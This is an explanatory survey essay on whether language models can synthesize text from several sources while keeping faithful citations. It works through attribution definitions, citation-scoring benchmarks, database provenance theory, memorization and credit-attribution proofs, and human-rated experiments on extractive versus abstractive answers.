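# Is there a tradeoff between generative synthesis and faithful source attribution?

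## What synthesis and attribution mean, and three forms of the question

Generative synthesis means producing new text that combines, condenses or draws conclusions from several sources. Source attribution means linking a claim in that text to the documents that support it or shaped it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search products, do a great deal of synthesis. Many of these products also attach citations, and since about 2021 researchers have argued over whether synthesis and attribution conflict. Systems that blend their sources may inevitably lose track of them, or today's systems may do so because of flaws that better engineering could fix.

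Suppose a model reads two short documents. Document A is a biographical note that gives the musician George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943. Document B is a catalogue entry that gives the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The model writes, "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out." Neither document states his age at the release, and a reader needs both dates to check it. The sensible citation is therefore to both documents, perhaps with a note that the age was calculated from the two dates, though the usual bracketed number has no room for such a note. The example is adapted from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which uses a single paragraph containing both dates.

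### From quotation to added knowledge

Besides joining two premises, a model can do other things with its sources. It can quote document B word for word. It can paraphrase: "Harrison's solo debut, *Wonderwall Music*, appeared in November 1968." It can drop detail: "Harrison put out a solo album in the 1960s." It can also add something that neither document contains, such as the true claim that *Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by any member of the Beatles.

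Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, put these operations on a scale. At the extractive end, the output is passages copied from the sources, as in a page of search results. At the abstractive end, the model rewrites the sources freely and adds to them. The points between are defined by entailment, which means that if one text is true, the other must be too. In quotation and paraphrase, the cited passages Q and the sentence u entail each other (Q ⇔ u), so they carry the same information. In what they call an entailed generation, Q entails u but u need not entail Q (Q ⇒ u), so the sentence may carry less information than its sources but never more. In an abstractive generation, only the cited part of the sentence has to follow from Q.

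Dropping detail and joining premises both count as Q ⇒ u, but they differ for anyone tracing sources. A single document still supports the whole claim when a model drops a detail, but not when it joins premises from different documents.

### Where the content of an answer comes from

In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual design for AI search, a program fetches documents and places them in the model's input (the prompt) before the model answers. Each document normally comes with a number or title that the model can copy. Parametric knowledge, by contrast, is what a model can state from its trained weights with no document in the prompt. Training adjusts billions of these numerical weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. According to *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), the model learns the assertion that the sky is blue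 but does not learn to associate those words with any individual document.

A single answer can draw on both retrieved passages and parametric knowledge. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators sort the statements in 1,200 answers by where the content came from. The answers came from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70b, that are now well behind the best. The annotators assigned 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier sentences of the answer, 3.1% to parametric knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. The 3.1% probably understates how much the models relied on parametric knowledge, because a fact counted as retrieved if a passage included it, even if the model would have produced it without the passage.

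### Support and cause

The annotators' difficulty comes from an ambiguity in the word "attribution". In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named two meanings that different research communities give the word. Corroborative attribution identifies documents that support a claim, whether or not the model used them. Contributive attribution identifies the documents that caused the model to produce the claim.

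They define corroborative attribution as a function that takes a piece of output z and a source s, and returns 1 if s corroborates z and 0 if not. "Corroborates" can mean an exact match, a valid paraphrase or entailment. The function doesn't take the model as an input, so the same documents would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it.

The contributive definition compares a model trained on a full collection of documents with one trained on the same collection without s, to measure how much difference s makes to z. Existing methods of this kind, known as training data attribution, mostly measure the change in the model's loss, a measure of its error. Influence functions, for example, estimate that change by formula. Loss is a poor measure of meaning, so Worledge and colleagues also proposed checking whether the answer itself changes. In their example, a user asks for the diameter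 of the moon and the model answers "3,475 kilometers". If the model trained without s answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", then s contributed, because the new answer does not imply the original. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", s did not contribute. In 2023 they knew of nobody who had tried this version on large language models.

That definition covers only training documents, but the same comparison can be made for the prompt by deleting a passage and seeing how the answer changes. *ContextCite* (2024) uses this approach and describes a case where the two kinds of attribution give different results. If a model misreads a fact in its prompt and writes something false, a search for corroboration may find no support for the statement, while a contributive method would identify the misread passage. A document can also support an answer without contributing to it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness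 in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers from its weights that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that agrees. The paper describes such a citation as correct but lacking citation faithfulness, meaning that the model did not rely on the source when it wrote the claim.

Contributive scores for passages in the prompt also depend on what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that knowledge in the weights can mask the effect of a passage. Deleting the passage may leave the answer unchanged because the model could state the fact without it. A model that had learned Harrison's birth date in training, for example, might need only document B to work out his age. Document A would still corroborate the sentence but contribute almost nothing to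 it, so a citation to both documents would be correct as corroboration but doubtful as a record of what contributed to the answer.

Researchers have studied attribution to sources supplied from outside the model far more than attribution to sources absorbed in training. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers, nearly all from before 2025. They counted 126 approaches that attribute to external sources and 25 that attribute to knowledge in the weights, with some papers in both groups. Most of the 25 only test what existing models do when asked for sources. Any general conclusion about synthesis and attribution therefore depends much more on evidence about external sources, which are easier to attribute.

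### The "according to" test and the scores built on it

The most widely used standard for corroboration comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who call a sentence s attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". The reader may reason across several passages, so "According to A and B, Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" passes. A sentence that depends on its context, such as "he was 25 years old", has to be spelled out in full before the reader judges it. The test does not check whether the source is true, so an accurate summary of a hoax passes.

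The test is less clear when a statement combines several premises. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of three named films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and consider the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know already that those three films make up the trilogy. That background knowledge varies from person to person, so the line between joining premises and adding knowledge is unclear. Xu and colleagues exclude from citation scoring any statement that the model reasons out from its own earlier sentences, such as the calories in an Oreo without its filling. Some of the sentences that involve the most synthesis are therefore not scored.

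Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, splits an answer into sentences and replaces the human reader with a model φ trained to recognize entailment. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. ALCE gives a sentence 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise, then averages over sentences. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they are attached to. A citation c scores 0 if its sentence s has a recall of 0, or if c is irrelevant, meaning that c alone does not entail s (φ(c, s) = 0) and the rest of the sentence's citations C entail it without c (φ(C∖{c}, s) = 1).

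Suppose the model also has a document C, an article on guitar tuning, and writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| The album appeared in November 1968. | B, C | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles. | A | 0 | A: 0 |

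Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. In the first row, neither document entails the sentence alone, but removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported, so neither is irrelevant. Document C is irrelevant because it does not entail its sentence alone and the support holds without it. The third sentence may be true, but document A does not contain that claim.

If the model omits the citation to A in the first sentence, recall falls to 1/3 and precision to 1/4. Document B still supplies half of what the reader needs, but it gets the same score as the article on guitar tuning. A system has an extra way to score zero on a claim that rests on two sources, so if citation scores fall as answers combine more sources, the scoring rule may cause some of the fall.

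A later benchmark, *MAVIS* (2025), gives half credit for partial support, which reduces the loss of recall. It calculates precision by averaging how well each cited document supports the sentence on its own. The first row's precision therefore drops to one half, even with both citations in place, because A and B each give only partial support. For the three sentences in the table, MAVIS's precision would be 33%, compared with 60% for ALCE, with the same answer and citations. Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared without knowing how each benchmark treats joint support.

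How far to trust the automatic judge depends on what one wants from it. Gao and colleagues found that it matched human annotators 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision, and they acknowledged that it wrongly penalizes some partly supporting citations. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between an entailment-based recall score and human ratings of citation quality. The two results are compatible, I think the reader will find, once

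 one compares the questions that the annotators answered. Gao's annotators judged whether the passages supported the sentence, which is also what the machine judges. Xu's annotators rated the citations from 1 to 5 and could mark one down because a better source was available. A science-fiction film script can entail a sentence about inertia, and it is still a poor thing to cite.

Citation scores also need a measure of answer quality beside them, because a system that does no synthesis can score almost perfectly on citation. Gao and colleagues tested a trivial system that returns the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result. It scored 98.7% on both citation measures but only 18.9% on correctness, the share of expected short answers that appear in the response. The version of ChatGPT they tested scored 40.4% on correctness.

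### The dispute, and three claims inside it

The argument began with search engines. In 2021, Metzler and colleagues at Google proposed replacing the search index with a single model that answers questions directly. Asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, the model would write one account drawn from many documents and cite evidence for its claims, as a good Wikipedia article does. They attributed existing models' lack of citations to training only on sequences of words, and suggested "corpus models" that would also learn which words go with which documents. In *Situating Search* (2022), Shah and Bender replied that nothing in such a design ensures a reliable link between the synthesized text and the page it cites. They also objected that a single blended answer hides the range of sources, a problem that more accurate citations would not solve. For example, someone looking for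 help against eviction needs to see that the offers come from governments, charities and predatory organizations. Shah and Bender asked for systems that display sources prominently, and in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) they again warned against rushing to use language models in search.

People who say that synthesis and attribution conflict can mean different things. The impossibility claim is that synthesis must lose provenance, the record of where a statement came from. A proof could establish this, for instance by showing that, under stated assumptions, different sets of sources lead to the same output, so nobody can infer the sources from the output. A single counterexample disproves it, and the Harrison sentence with its two citations is already one for corroborative attribution to documents in the prompt. The claim is still debatable for contributive attribution to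 training data, where many pages may each have had a small effect on the weights.

The cost claim is that a system can do both, but that keeping provenance makes its answers less useful, less fluent or less complete. Worledge and colleagues defend a version of it, reporting that as answers move from extractive to abstractive, people find them more useful but fewer sentences carry proper citations. Experiments bear on this claim if they hold the question and the sources fixed, change one thing about the answer, and measure both answer quality and citation quality. A method that improves both would show that earlier systems could have done better, but a tradeoff could remain among the best systems that anyone can build.

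The tendency claim is only that present systems tend to lose provenance. Audits of products and tests of current models can settle it for the systems they cover, for as long as those systems stay in use, but they cannot establish why the loss occurs. If an audit finds that half the sentences in a product's answers lack support, the cause could be a limit that no design can escape, a sacrifice that the developer chose not to make, or neglect. Telling these apart requires changing the system and checking whether the loss goes away.

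## What theory says about combining sources and keeping track of them

Databases are a good place to test the impossibility claim, which holds that combining sources must destroy the record of where the result came from. A query can merge thousands of records into one line of output, and computer scientists have worked out exactly what a system has to store to trace that line back. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes "why" provenance, the source data that influenced the existence of a result, from "where" provenance, the locations from which the query extracted it. The number 25 in the sentence about George Harrison's age has why-provenance (the two dates) but no where-provenance, because neither document contains the number.

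### Exact records in databases

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) showed in *Provenance Semirings* how a database can carry a full record through a query. Take three rows. Row r gives Harrison's year of birth as 1943. Row s lists *Wonderwall Music* as one of his albums. Row t comes from a magazine's list of albums by musicians born in 1943, which includes *Wonderwall Music*. A user asks for every album by a musician born in 1943. The system matches births to albums by the musician's name, adds the magazine's list, and returns *Wonderwall Music* with the annotation

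r·s + t

The product means that the result needs both r and s, and the sum means that either route is enough. Each database operation has a rule for combining annotations. Joining two rows multiplies their annotations. When merging two tables or dropping a column produces identical rows, the system adds their annotations. Because the system applies these rules at every step, the final annotation records exactly how the query reached the result.

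A user can also work out from the annotation what happens when a source fails. If the birth year turns out to be wrong, the user sets r to 0 and the other letters to 1. The value is then 0·1 + 1 = 1, so the result still stands. If the magazine's list is unreliable too, the value falls to 0. Green and colleagues proved that substituting values afterwards always gives the same answer as running the query again on the changed data. Database software also relies on certain equivalences. For instance, joining a table to two merged tables gives the same rows as joining it to each of them and merging afterwards. Green and colleagues also proved that these equivalences hold for annotated tables exactly when the annotations obey the school rules for addition and multiplication (subtraction isn't required), so the choice of algebra is not arbitrary. Mathematicians call an algebra that obeys these rules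 a commutative semiring.

A plain list of sources holds less information than a full annotation. In one of their examples, two output rows both depend on the records r and s, so the plain list for each is {r, s}. The full annotations are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The squared terms show that the query can derive the first row from r alone and the second from s alone. If r is untrustworthy, only the second row can still be derived without it. The citations after a sentence in a chatbot's answer are usually a plain list, so a reader can't tell from them whether two cited pages are both needed to support the sentence or either is enough.

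Full records can become very large. Suppose a result needs n facts, and two sources state each of them. The annotation is (x₁ + y₁)·(x₂ + y₂)·…·(xₙ + yₙ), which has 2n letters, but multiplying it out gives 2ⁿ terms, one for each way of choosing the sources. For 20 facts, that means 40 letters or more than a million terms. *PUG* (2018), a system that explains why rows are present in a query's output or missing from it, uses the factored form for this reason.

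Factoring doesn't always help. For queries that follow chains of links, such as connecting flights between two cities, *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) notes that any written-out formula for the full record grows faster than every polynomial in the size of the data. A circuit, which computes each shared piece once and reuses it, can stay at polynomial size if the record leaves out any derivation that merely adds unneeded sources to another. The overhead can be modest in practice. Gatterbauer's lecture notes, *Principles of scalable data management*, quote about 30% for ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system that keeps such records.

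All of this depends on knowing what each operation does. A language model computes each word from the whole prompt through billions of multiplications, with no separate step that joins two records or merges two tables. Nobody has rules for turning those multiplications into sums and products of sources. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, therefore work backwards from the answer to find a small set of input sentences that leads the same model to an equivalent answer, but no longer does so if any one sentence is removed. Trying every possible set takes 2ⁿ runs for n sentences. Deleting one sentence at a time took more than two hours on documents averaging 9,000 tokens (pieces of words) and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. Their method, BLIP, costs roughly as much as the original question.

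In the database queries that Green and colleagues cover, extra records can add results but never remove them. Lin and colleagues also found that this rule doesn't always hold for language models. When they took a set of sentences sufficient to reproduce an answer and added others from the same document, three models reproduced the answer only about 90% of the time. For some questions, a sufficient set also explains very little. If a document contains the numbers 1 to 5 and the question asks for their average, the number 3 alone is enough to reproduce the answer.

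One response is to make the system reason by explicit rules. *PAGR* (2026) proposes accepting an inferred fact only if it comes with a witness that a program can check, which makes semiring annotations usable again. Such a system can state only what its rules derive from certified facts, so it gives up much of the freedom that makes language models useful. The database results show that the impossibility claim does not hold in general, since a system can join and merge sources and still keep a perfect record of them, but they do not provide a way to keep that record for a model that writes freely.

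### When different sources lead to the same sentence

One narrow version of the impossibility claim is true. If two different sets of sources, S₁ and S₂, would both lead a system to write the sentence y, then any procedure that looks only at y must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. For example, a model could write that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out either after combining two dates or after reading a magazine profile that mentions his age.

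A reader who has both a sentence and the available sources may still be unable to tell which sources contributed to it. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) describes a table that includes the rows t = (1, 2) and t′ = (1, 3). One query returns every row. Another returns every row that shares its first value with some row in the table, which is also every row, because each row matches itself. The two queries give the same output on any database, but the annotation recording how (1, 2) was derived is t under the first query and t² + t·t′ under the second. Someone who has the complete table and output, but not the query, therefore cannot tell whether t′ contributed to (1, 2).

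That person can still recover the smallest sufficient sets of records, which, as Cheney and colleagues explain, are the same for all equivalent queries. Here the only such set is {t}. The two kinds of attribution differ in the same way. Anyone can check whether sources corroborate a claim without knowing how it was produced, but the output and the sources may not be enough to establish what contributed to it.

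A record made at the time removes the ambiguity, because the system outputs the pair (y, S) instead of y alone. The record can be short. If a system writes a sentence from two of 100 retrieved passages, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so 13 bits are enough to identify the pair used, which is less space than two characters of ordinary text take up. Cheney and colleagues call this approach eager, in contrast to a lazy approach that reconstructs provenance later from the sources, the output and the query. The lazy approach adds no work while the query runs, but it fails if the sources are no longer available.

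For language models, the many-to-one argument applies mainly to citations added after the text is written. A program that searches for a page matching a finished sentence may find excellent support, but it cannot establish from the sentence that the model relied on that page. The argument doesn't rule out a model keeping a record as it writes. The harder problem is deciding what to record, since every passage in the prompt affects the computation at least slightly.

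Training raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because different collections of documents could produce a model that gives the same answer. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance in language models, concludes that training loses provenance unless some active process preserves it. Developers could log every training document, but the log might list billions of documents without showing which ones mattered for a particular claim.

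### How one example's influence shrinks

Each document may have had only a small effect on the output. Suppose each of 1,000 documents counts as a vote of 0 or 1 on some question, and a simple learner answers "yes" with a probability equal to the average vote. If 400 of the votes are 1, that probability is 40%. Changing one vote moves it by a tenth of a percentage point. With a million documents, it moves by a ten-thousandth of a point. In general, changing one of n numbers between 0 and 1 shifts their average by at most 1/n.

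Changing k of the n numbers, however, can shift the average by as much as k/n, so a group of documents that keeps its share of the collection keeps its effect as the collection grows. If all the documents that voted 1 had voted 0, the probability of "yes" would fall from 40% to zero, whether there were 400 such documents or 400,000.

Theorists have two standard ways of describing learners with this kind of insensitivity. A learner has uniform stability γ if changing any one training example changes the probabilities of its predictions, on any input, by at most γ. The voting learner has γ = 1/n. Differential privacy is a related condition, which computer scientists developed so that nobody could tell from a program's output whether it had used a particular person's data. Let P and Q be the probabilities of the program's outputs on two datasets that differ in one example. The program is (ε,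 δ)-differentially private if, for every possible event E,

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ

and the same holds with P and Q exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an output that had a 20% chance on one dataset can have at most about a 22.1% chance on the other. The guarantee weakens for groups. For 50 examples ε becomes 5, and since e⁵ is about 148, the limit on a group of that size is very loose.

These facts make it hard to name individual training documents as causes. Retraining the voting learner without one of the 400 documents would change its answer by less than a tenth of a point, so a leave-one-out test would find almost no contribution from any of them, although together they are the only reason it ever answers "yes". An accurate contributive citation would have to name the group. But the mathematics doesn't establish that language models are like the voting learner. Ordinary training doesn't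 enforce stability or privacy, and how widely influence spreads in a real model has to be measured.

### Why rare facts need individual examples

There are theoretical reasons to doubt that an accurate model could be so stable on everything it knows. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers a learner that has to label items from many categories, a few common and most rare, such as photographs of bird species. Some species appear only once in the training data. If the learner can't work out the right label another way, it must either remember that example or mislabel the species in future.

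Remembering a species helps only if it will turn up again. A species with a true frequency of about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, is common enough to matter, but a far rarer one is not. The learner cannot tell from a single example which kind it has seen. In a long-tailed distribution, species with frequencies around 1/n together make up a substantial share of future cases. The learner therefore does best by remembering every one-off example, including those that turn out to be useless.

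Feldman puts a price on failing to do so:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected true frequency of a category that appeared exactly once. One of his calculations uses 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples, with the frequency of the i-th most common category proportional to 1/i. Each one-off example that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its error rate. About 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten possible labels, failing to fit them raises the error rate by about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate of about 15%. This increase almost disappears if no categories have frequencies near 1/n, so the result depends on the long tail.

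Feldman's definition of memorization links this to attribution. A training example's memorization score is the probability that the learner labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability when that example is left out. This is the same leave-one-out effect that is tiny for the voting learner. If a model gave an obscure musician's birth date correctly 90% of the time after training on the only page that states it, and 1% of the time otherwise, the corresponding score would be 0.89. Differential privacy caps the score at e^ε − 1 + δ, or about 0.11 when ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. A learner under a tight privacy guarantee therefore cannot retain one-off facts reliably, and Feldman shows that the loss of accuracy can be greater for smaller groups in the data.

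Experiments on image classifiers fit the theory. Feldman cites a 2017 comparison in which a model trained with privacy recognized house numbers in photographs with 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same kind of model trained without it. In later work, he and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs in which one unusual training image was responsible for the model correctly labeling a similar test image.

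Feldman's theorem concerns classifiers that assign labels, and a model that writes text is more complicated. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, warns that it is unclear how far such results carry over to more typical datasets. If they do carry over to language models, a model that correctly states a fact found on only one page, without looking it up, probably depends largely on that page for its answer, and a contributive method would have a specific source to find. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the idea to synthesis, arguing that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. None of this implies that a model can report which page it learned from. A system also doesn't have to memorize rare facts if it can retrieve the page when someone asks.

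### Crediting only the examples that matter

In *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) study how a learner might use a few examples heavily, name them, and remain insensitive to the rest. Their principle is that someone who doesn't credit an earlier work should have been able to produce the same thing without knowing about it. They quote a 1991 US Supreme Court opinion, according to which two identical poems are both original if each poet was ignorant of the other.

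In the formal version, a learner takes a dataset S and returns an output together with a list R of credited examples. The definition compares two distributions for each example z that the learner doesn't always credit: its outputs on S when it doesn't credit z, and its outputs when z is removed from S. The learner is an (ε, δ)-counterfactual credit attributor if the two distributions are close, in the sense of differential privacy, for every such z. A learner that never credits anything must be differentially private to meet the definition, and one that credits everything meets it trivially, so the interesting cases are those where R is short.

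Suppose the learner must work out an exam's pass mark from marks labeled "pass" or "fail." It places the boundary halfway between the highest failing mark and the lowest passing mark, and credits those two results. Deleting any other result leaves the boundary unchanged, so the learner meets the definition with ε = δ = 0 and two credits, however many marks it has. Livni and colleagues give the general version, a support vector machine, whose boundary depends only on the data points nearest to it.

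They prove that short lists are possible far beyond this example, for every class of yes-or-no rules that a program can learn from random examples in the standard theoretical sense. Each such class has a learner that satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0 and credits on the order of d·log n examples, where d measures how flexible the rules are and n is the number of examples. Squaring the size of the dataset only doubles that bound. The proof uses a version of AdaBoost, a method that combines many crude rules into an accurate one. It is not known whether the number of credits has to grow with n.

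Livni and colleagues prove a different result for when the choice of examples to credit must itself be differentially private. For any class of rules, either a learner could have managed with differential privacy and no credits, or it must credit on the order of 1/α examples to reach an error rate of α. In the second case, the uncredited data hardly helps, since about d/α examples are enough to learn the rule without any privacy. This happens because a private selection can't favor useful examples by much. If 10% of the data is useful and ε is 0.1, at most about 11% of the selected examples will be useful on average, ignoring a small term in δ.

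Thus, at least for yes-or-no rules, a result learned from a large collection can be traced to a short list of examples. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) objects that for a language model, the list would apply to the trained model as a whole and so would be the same for every answer. The paper studies a more practical goal, in which a model credits each text it writes to documents in a database it can consult while writing.

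Language models write one token at a time, so an obvious plan is to get the credit right for each token and combine the lists. Cohen and Zhang show that this can fail completely. Their counterexample has one document and a model that writes two letters. The first letter is "a" with a small probability, say 1%, and "b" otherwise, whether or not the document is there, so the model gives no credit for it. After "a", the model without the document always writes "b". With the document, it writes "a" half the time and credits the document, and writes "b" without credit the other half. After "b" it always writes "a", and it credits the document whenever the document is present. Each step on its own satisfies the definition perfectly. The complete texts come out as follows:

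| Text | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5%, credited | never |
| ab | 0.5%, not credited | 1% |
| ba | 99%, credited | 99% |

When the document is present but gets no credit, the model always writes "ab", whereas without the document it would do so only 1% of the time. The two cases should look alike, but they are almost opposite. Part of the problem is that the definition allows the model to credit the document for the letter after "b", even though the document makes no difference to that letter. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether a simple extra condition on each step would prevent the failure.

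They also consider adding credit to an existing model with a program that can query the model but cannot look inside it. The program has to leave the model's output probabilities unchanged and keep credits close to the minimum. They prove that for texts of ℓ tokens, the program needs at least on the order of 2^ℓ/(ℓ log ℓ) queries in the worst case, which is impractical for even a short paragraph. The proof uses models that each contain a secret string of ℓ bits. The document affects the last bit only if the text so far matches the secret string, and finding that string takes an exponential number of guesses.

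Cohen and Zhang point out that in these models the document changes the output probabilities by at most 2^−ℓ, far too little for anyone to notice, yet the definition still requires the program to credit it a fixed share of the time. They take this as a reason to question the definition. Their bound also assumes δ = 0 and no access to the model's internals, and the problem becomes easy for the models in the proof once one knows how they work. The result therefore counts against exact credit added to an arbitrary model from outside. It leaves open whether approximate credit, or a model designed to give credit from the start, could succeed.

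## Experiments that vary the wording and the size of the cited passage

The proofs don't show how much keeping track of sources reduces an answer's usefulness in practice. An experiment can measure this by keeping the question and the sources the same, changing how the answer uses the sources, and recording how useful the answer is and how well its citations support it. Worledge and colleagues, who proposed the scale from extractive to abstractive answers, ran the most direct early test of this kind in 2024.

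They also surveyed 200 people, evenly divided among four generations, about where they would look for help with a medical issue, their taxes, a trivia game and explaining science to a young niece. Respondents who had used both search engines and chatbots tended to choose search engines when the stakes were high, and chatbots for lower-stakes tasks that needed more research. They valued search engines for their reliability, their variety of sources and the chance to see where an answer came from, and chatbots for their convenience and personalized answers. The chatbots in the comparison gave no citations, because few respondents had used tools that combine search and chat, so the survey didn't measure how much usefulness people would give up for better citations.

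### Five kinds of answer from the same quotations

The main experiment used 480 questions from four sets: real Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and requests for medical advice. For the first two sets, a program picked the ten most relevant passages from the top 50 Google results. The other two sets came with passages known to contain the answer.

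GPT-4, a model that is now long outdated, wrote a quoted answer from these passages and then revised that answer in three ways. With the list of passages itself, that gave one kind of answer for each point on the scale:

| Kind of answer | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|
| Extractive | List of source passages, about 1,000 characters each |
| Quoted | GPT-4 joins word-for-word quotations with as few words of its own as possible |
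| Paraphrased | GPT-4 rewords the quoted answer |
| Entailed | GPT-4 makes the quoted answer more concise |
| Abstractive | GPT-4 improves the quoted answer by adding information |

One question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations about the films and their directors and never answered the question. The paraphrased answer gave the same facts in new words, also without a conclusion. The entailed answer began with "No", named the two directors and their nationalities, and cited three passages.

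Worledge and colleagues compared these five kinds of answer with answers from two systems that work differently. In one, GPT-4 answered without seeing any documents, and Google's Vertex software then looked for passages to support each sentence. The other was Google's Gemini app as of August and September 2024. Thirty-one paid annotators rated fluency and usefulness on three-point scales and judged whether the citations supported everything in each sentence, while a timer recorded how long that check took.

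The shares below follow from the study's counts of citation failures. Extractive answers are missing because they consist of their sources.

| System | Fully supported | No citation | Only irrelevant citations | Partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90.3% | 6.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Paraphrased | 88.7% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Entailed | 85.2% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 9.9% |
| Abstractive | 76.2% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
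| GPT-4 + Vertex | 43.5% | 38.3% | 6.6% | 11.6% |
| Gemini | 16.8% | 69.7% | 4.6% | 8.9% |

Worledge and colleagues' own averages for the last two systems are 43.4% and 15.0%.

Annotators found the answers more fluent and more useful as they moved away from quotation. The study reports that usefulness rose by over 200% from the list of passages to GPT-4 with Vertex. An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so that percentage must come from a rescaled score and is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. A better guide is that when a quoted answer received less than full marks for usefulness, the paraphrased version got full marks in 65.4% of cases and the entailed version in 89.6%.

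The reasons for low ratings varied with the type of question. Among the low-rated quoted answers to questions that needed several articles, 52.5% gave the premises without the conclusion. Of those meant for third-graders, 71.8% had an unsuitable style, such as an account of the Episcopal Church that used the word "bicameral". Of the low-rated medical answers, 80% were too long. Paraphrasing can simplify the words, but it can't draw a conclusion or leave anything out. On the medical and multi-article questions, paraphrased answers were no more useful than quoted ones. Entailed answers were more useful, so the improvement on those questions came from synthesis.

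Checking became slower, though. Simply rewording the quotations added over 40% to the time annotators needed per sentence, and sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took up to three times as long as quoted ones. The increase also appeared among fully supported sentences, so annotators weren't just spending longer on faulty citations. More citations per sentence probably explain some of the increase, since cited sentences averaged 1.19 citations in quoted answers and 1.90 in entailed ones. But Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than those in any of the five main conditions. Entailed answers were much shorter than quoted ones, at 33 words against 57, but where every sentence had a citation, checking the whole entailed answer still took about as long or longer.

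### How much of the loss comes from synthesis

Worledge and colleagues report that the share of properly cited sentences falls by up to 50% as answers become more abstractive. That figure compares the list of passages with GPT-4 plus Vertex, which differ in much more than wording. GPT-4 wrote those answers without access to sources, and separate software chose the citations afterward. Either difference could have lowered the share.

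The abstractive condition is a closer comparison, since GPT-4 worked from the quoted answer. But it was told to add information beyond the quotations, and a system has more trouble citing facts it adds from its weights when the documents don't contain them. Some of the fall from 90.3% to 76.2% therefore follows from the design.

The entailed condition is a fairer test, because GPT-4 could condense and draw conclusions but wasn't told to add anything. Full support fell from 90.3% to 85.2%. The entailed answers also had far fewer sentences, so they contained fewer badly cited sentences in total (115 compared with 134).

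Although the overall change was small, partly supported sentences rose from 2.5% to 9.9%, while sentences with no citation became rarer. One would expect this rise if joining facts makes citation harder, because a sentence that rests on two quotations needs both to be fully supported. Partly supported sentences are also worse for readers than uncited ones, because readers can see that a citation is missing but have to read the source to find out that a citation supports only part of a sentence.

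Five points could underestimate how much synthesis weakens attribution in ordinary use, because GPT-4 chose its quotations before condensing them, whereas most systems have to find evidence in long documents while composing the answer. It could also be an overestimate, because GPT-4 assigned citations to its revised answers in a separate step, and a better method for that step might have found the missing quotations without changing the text.

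Gemini's weaker attribution is hard to explain as a tradeoff for more useful answers. Annotators found its answers about as fluent and useful as the entailed ones, but far fewer of its sentences were fully supported, mostly because they had no citations. Worledge and colleagues suggest that speed and interface design may have limited Gemini's citations. They acknowledge that their own method was too slow and used too much computing power for a commercial product. Part of the tradeoff may therefore be that keeping provenance takes more time and money, with little loss of quality.

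### The earlier tradeoff in summarization

Summarization researchers had already found that systems make fewer errors when they copy more. This made progress hard to judge, because a new method could look more faithful just by copying more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tried to separate real gains in faithfulness from the effect of copying. They sorted training examples into four groups by how many of the summary's words came from the article, and trained a copy of BART, a small language model, on each group. Human judges then rated each model's summaries of 200 articles.

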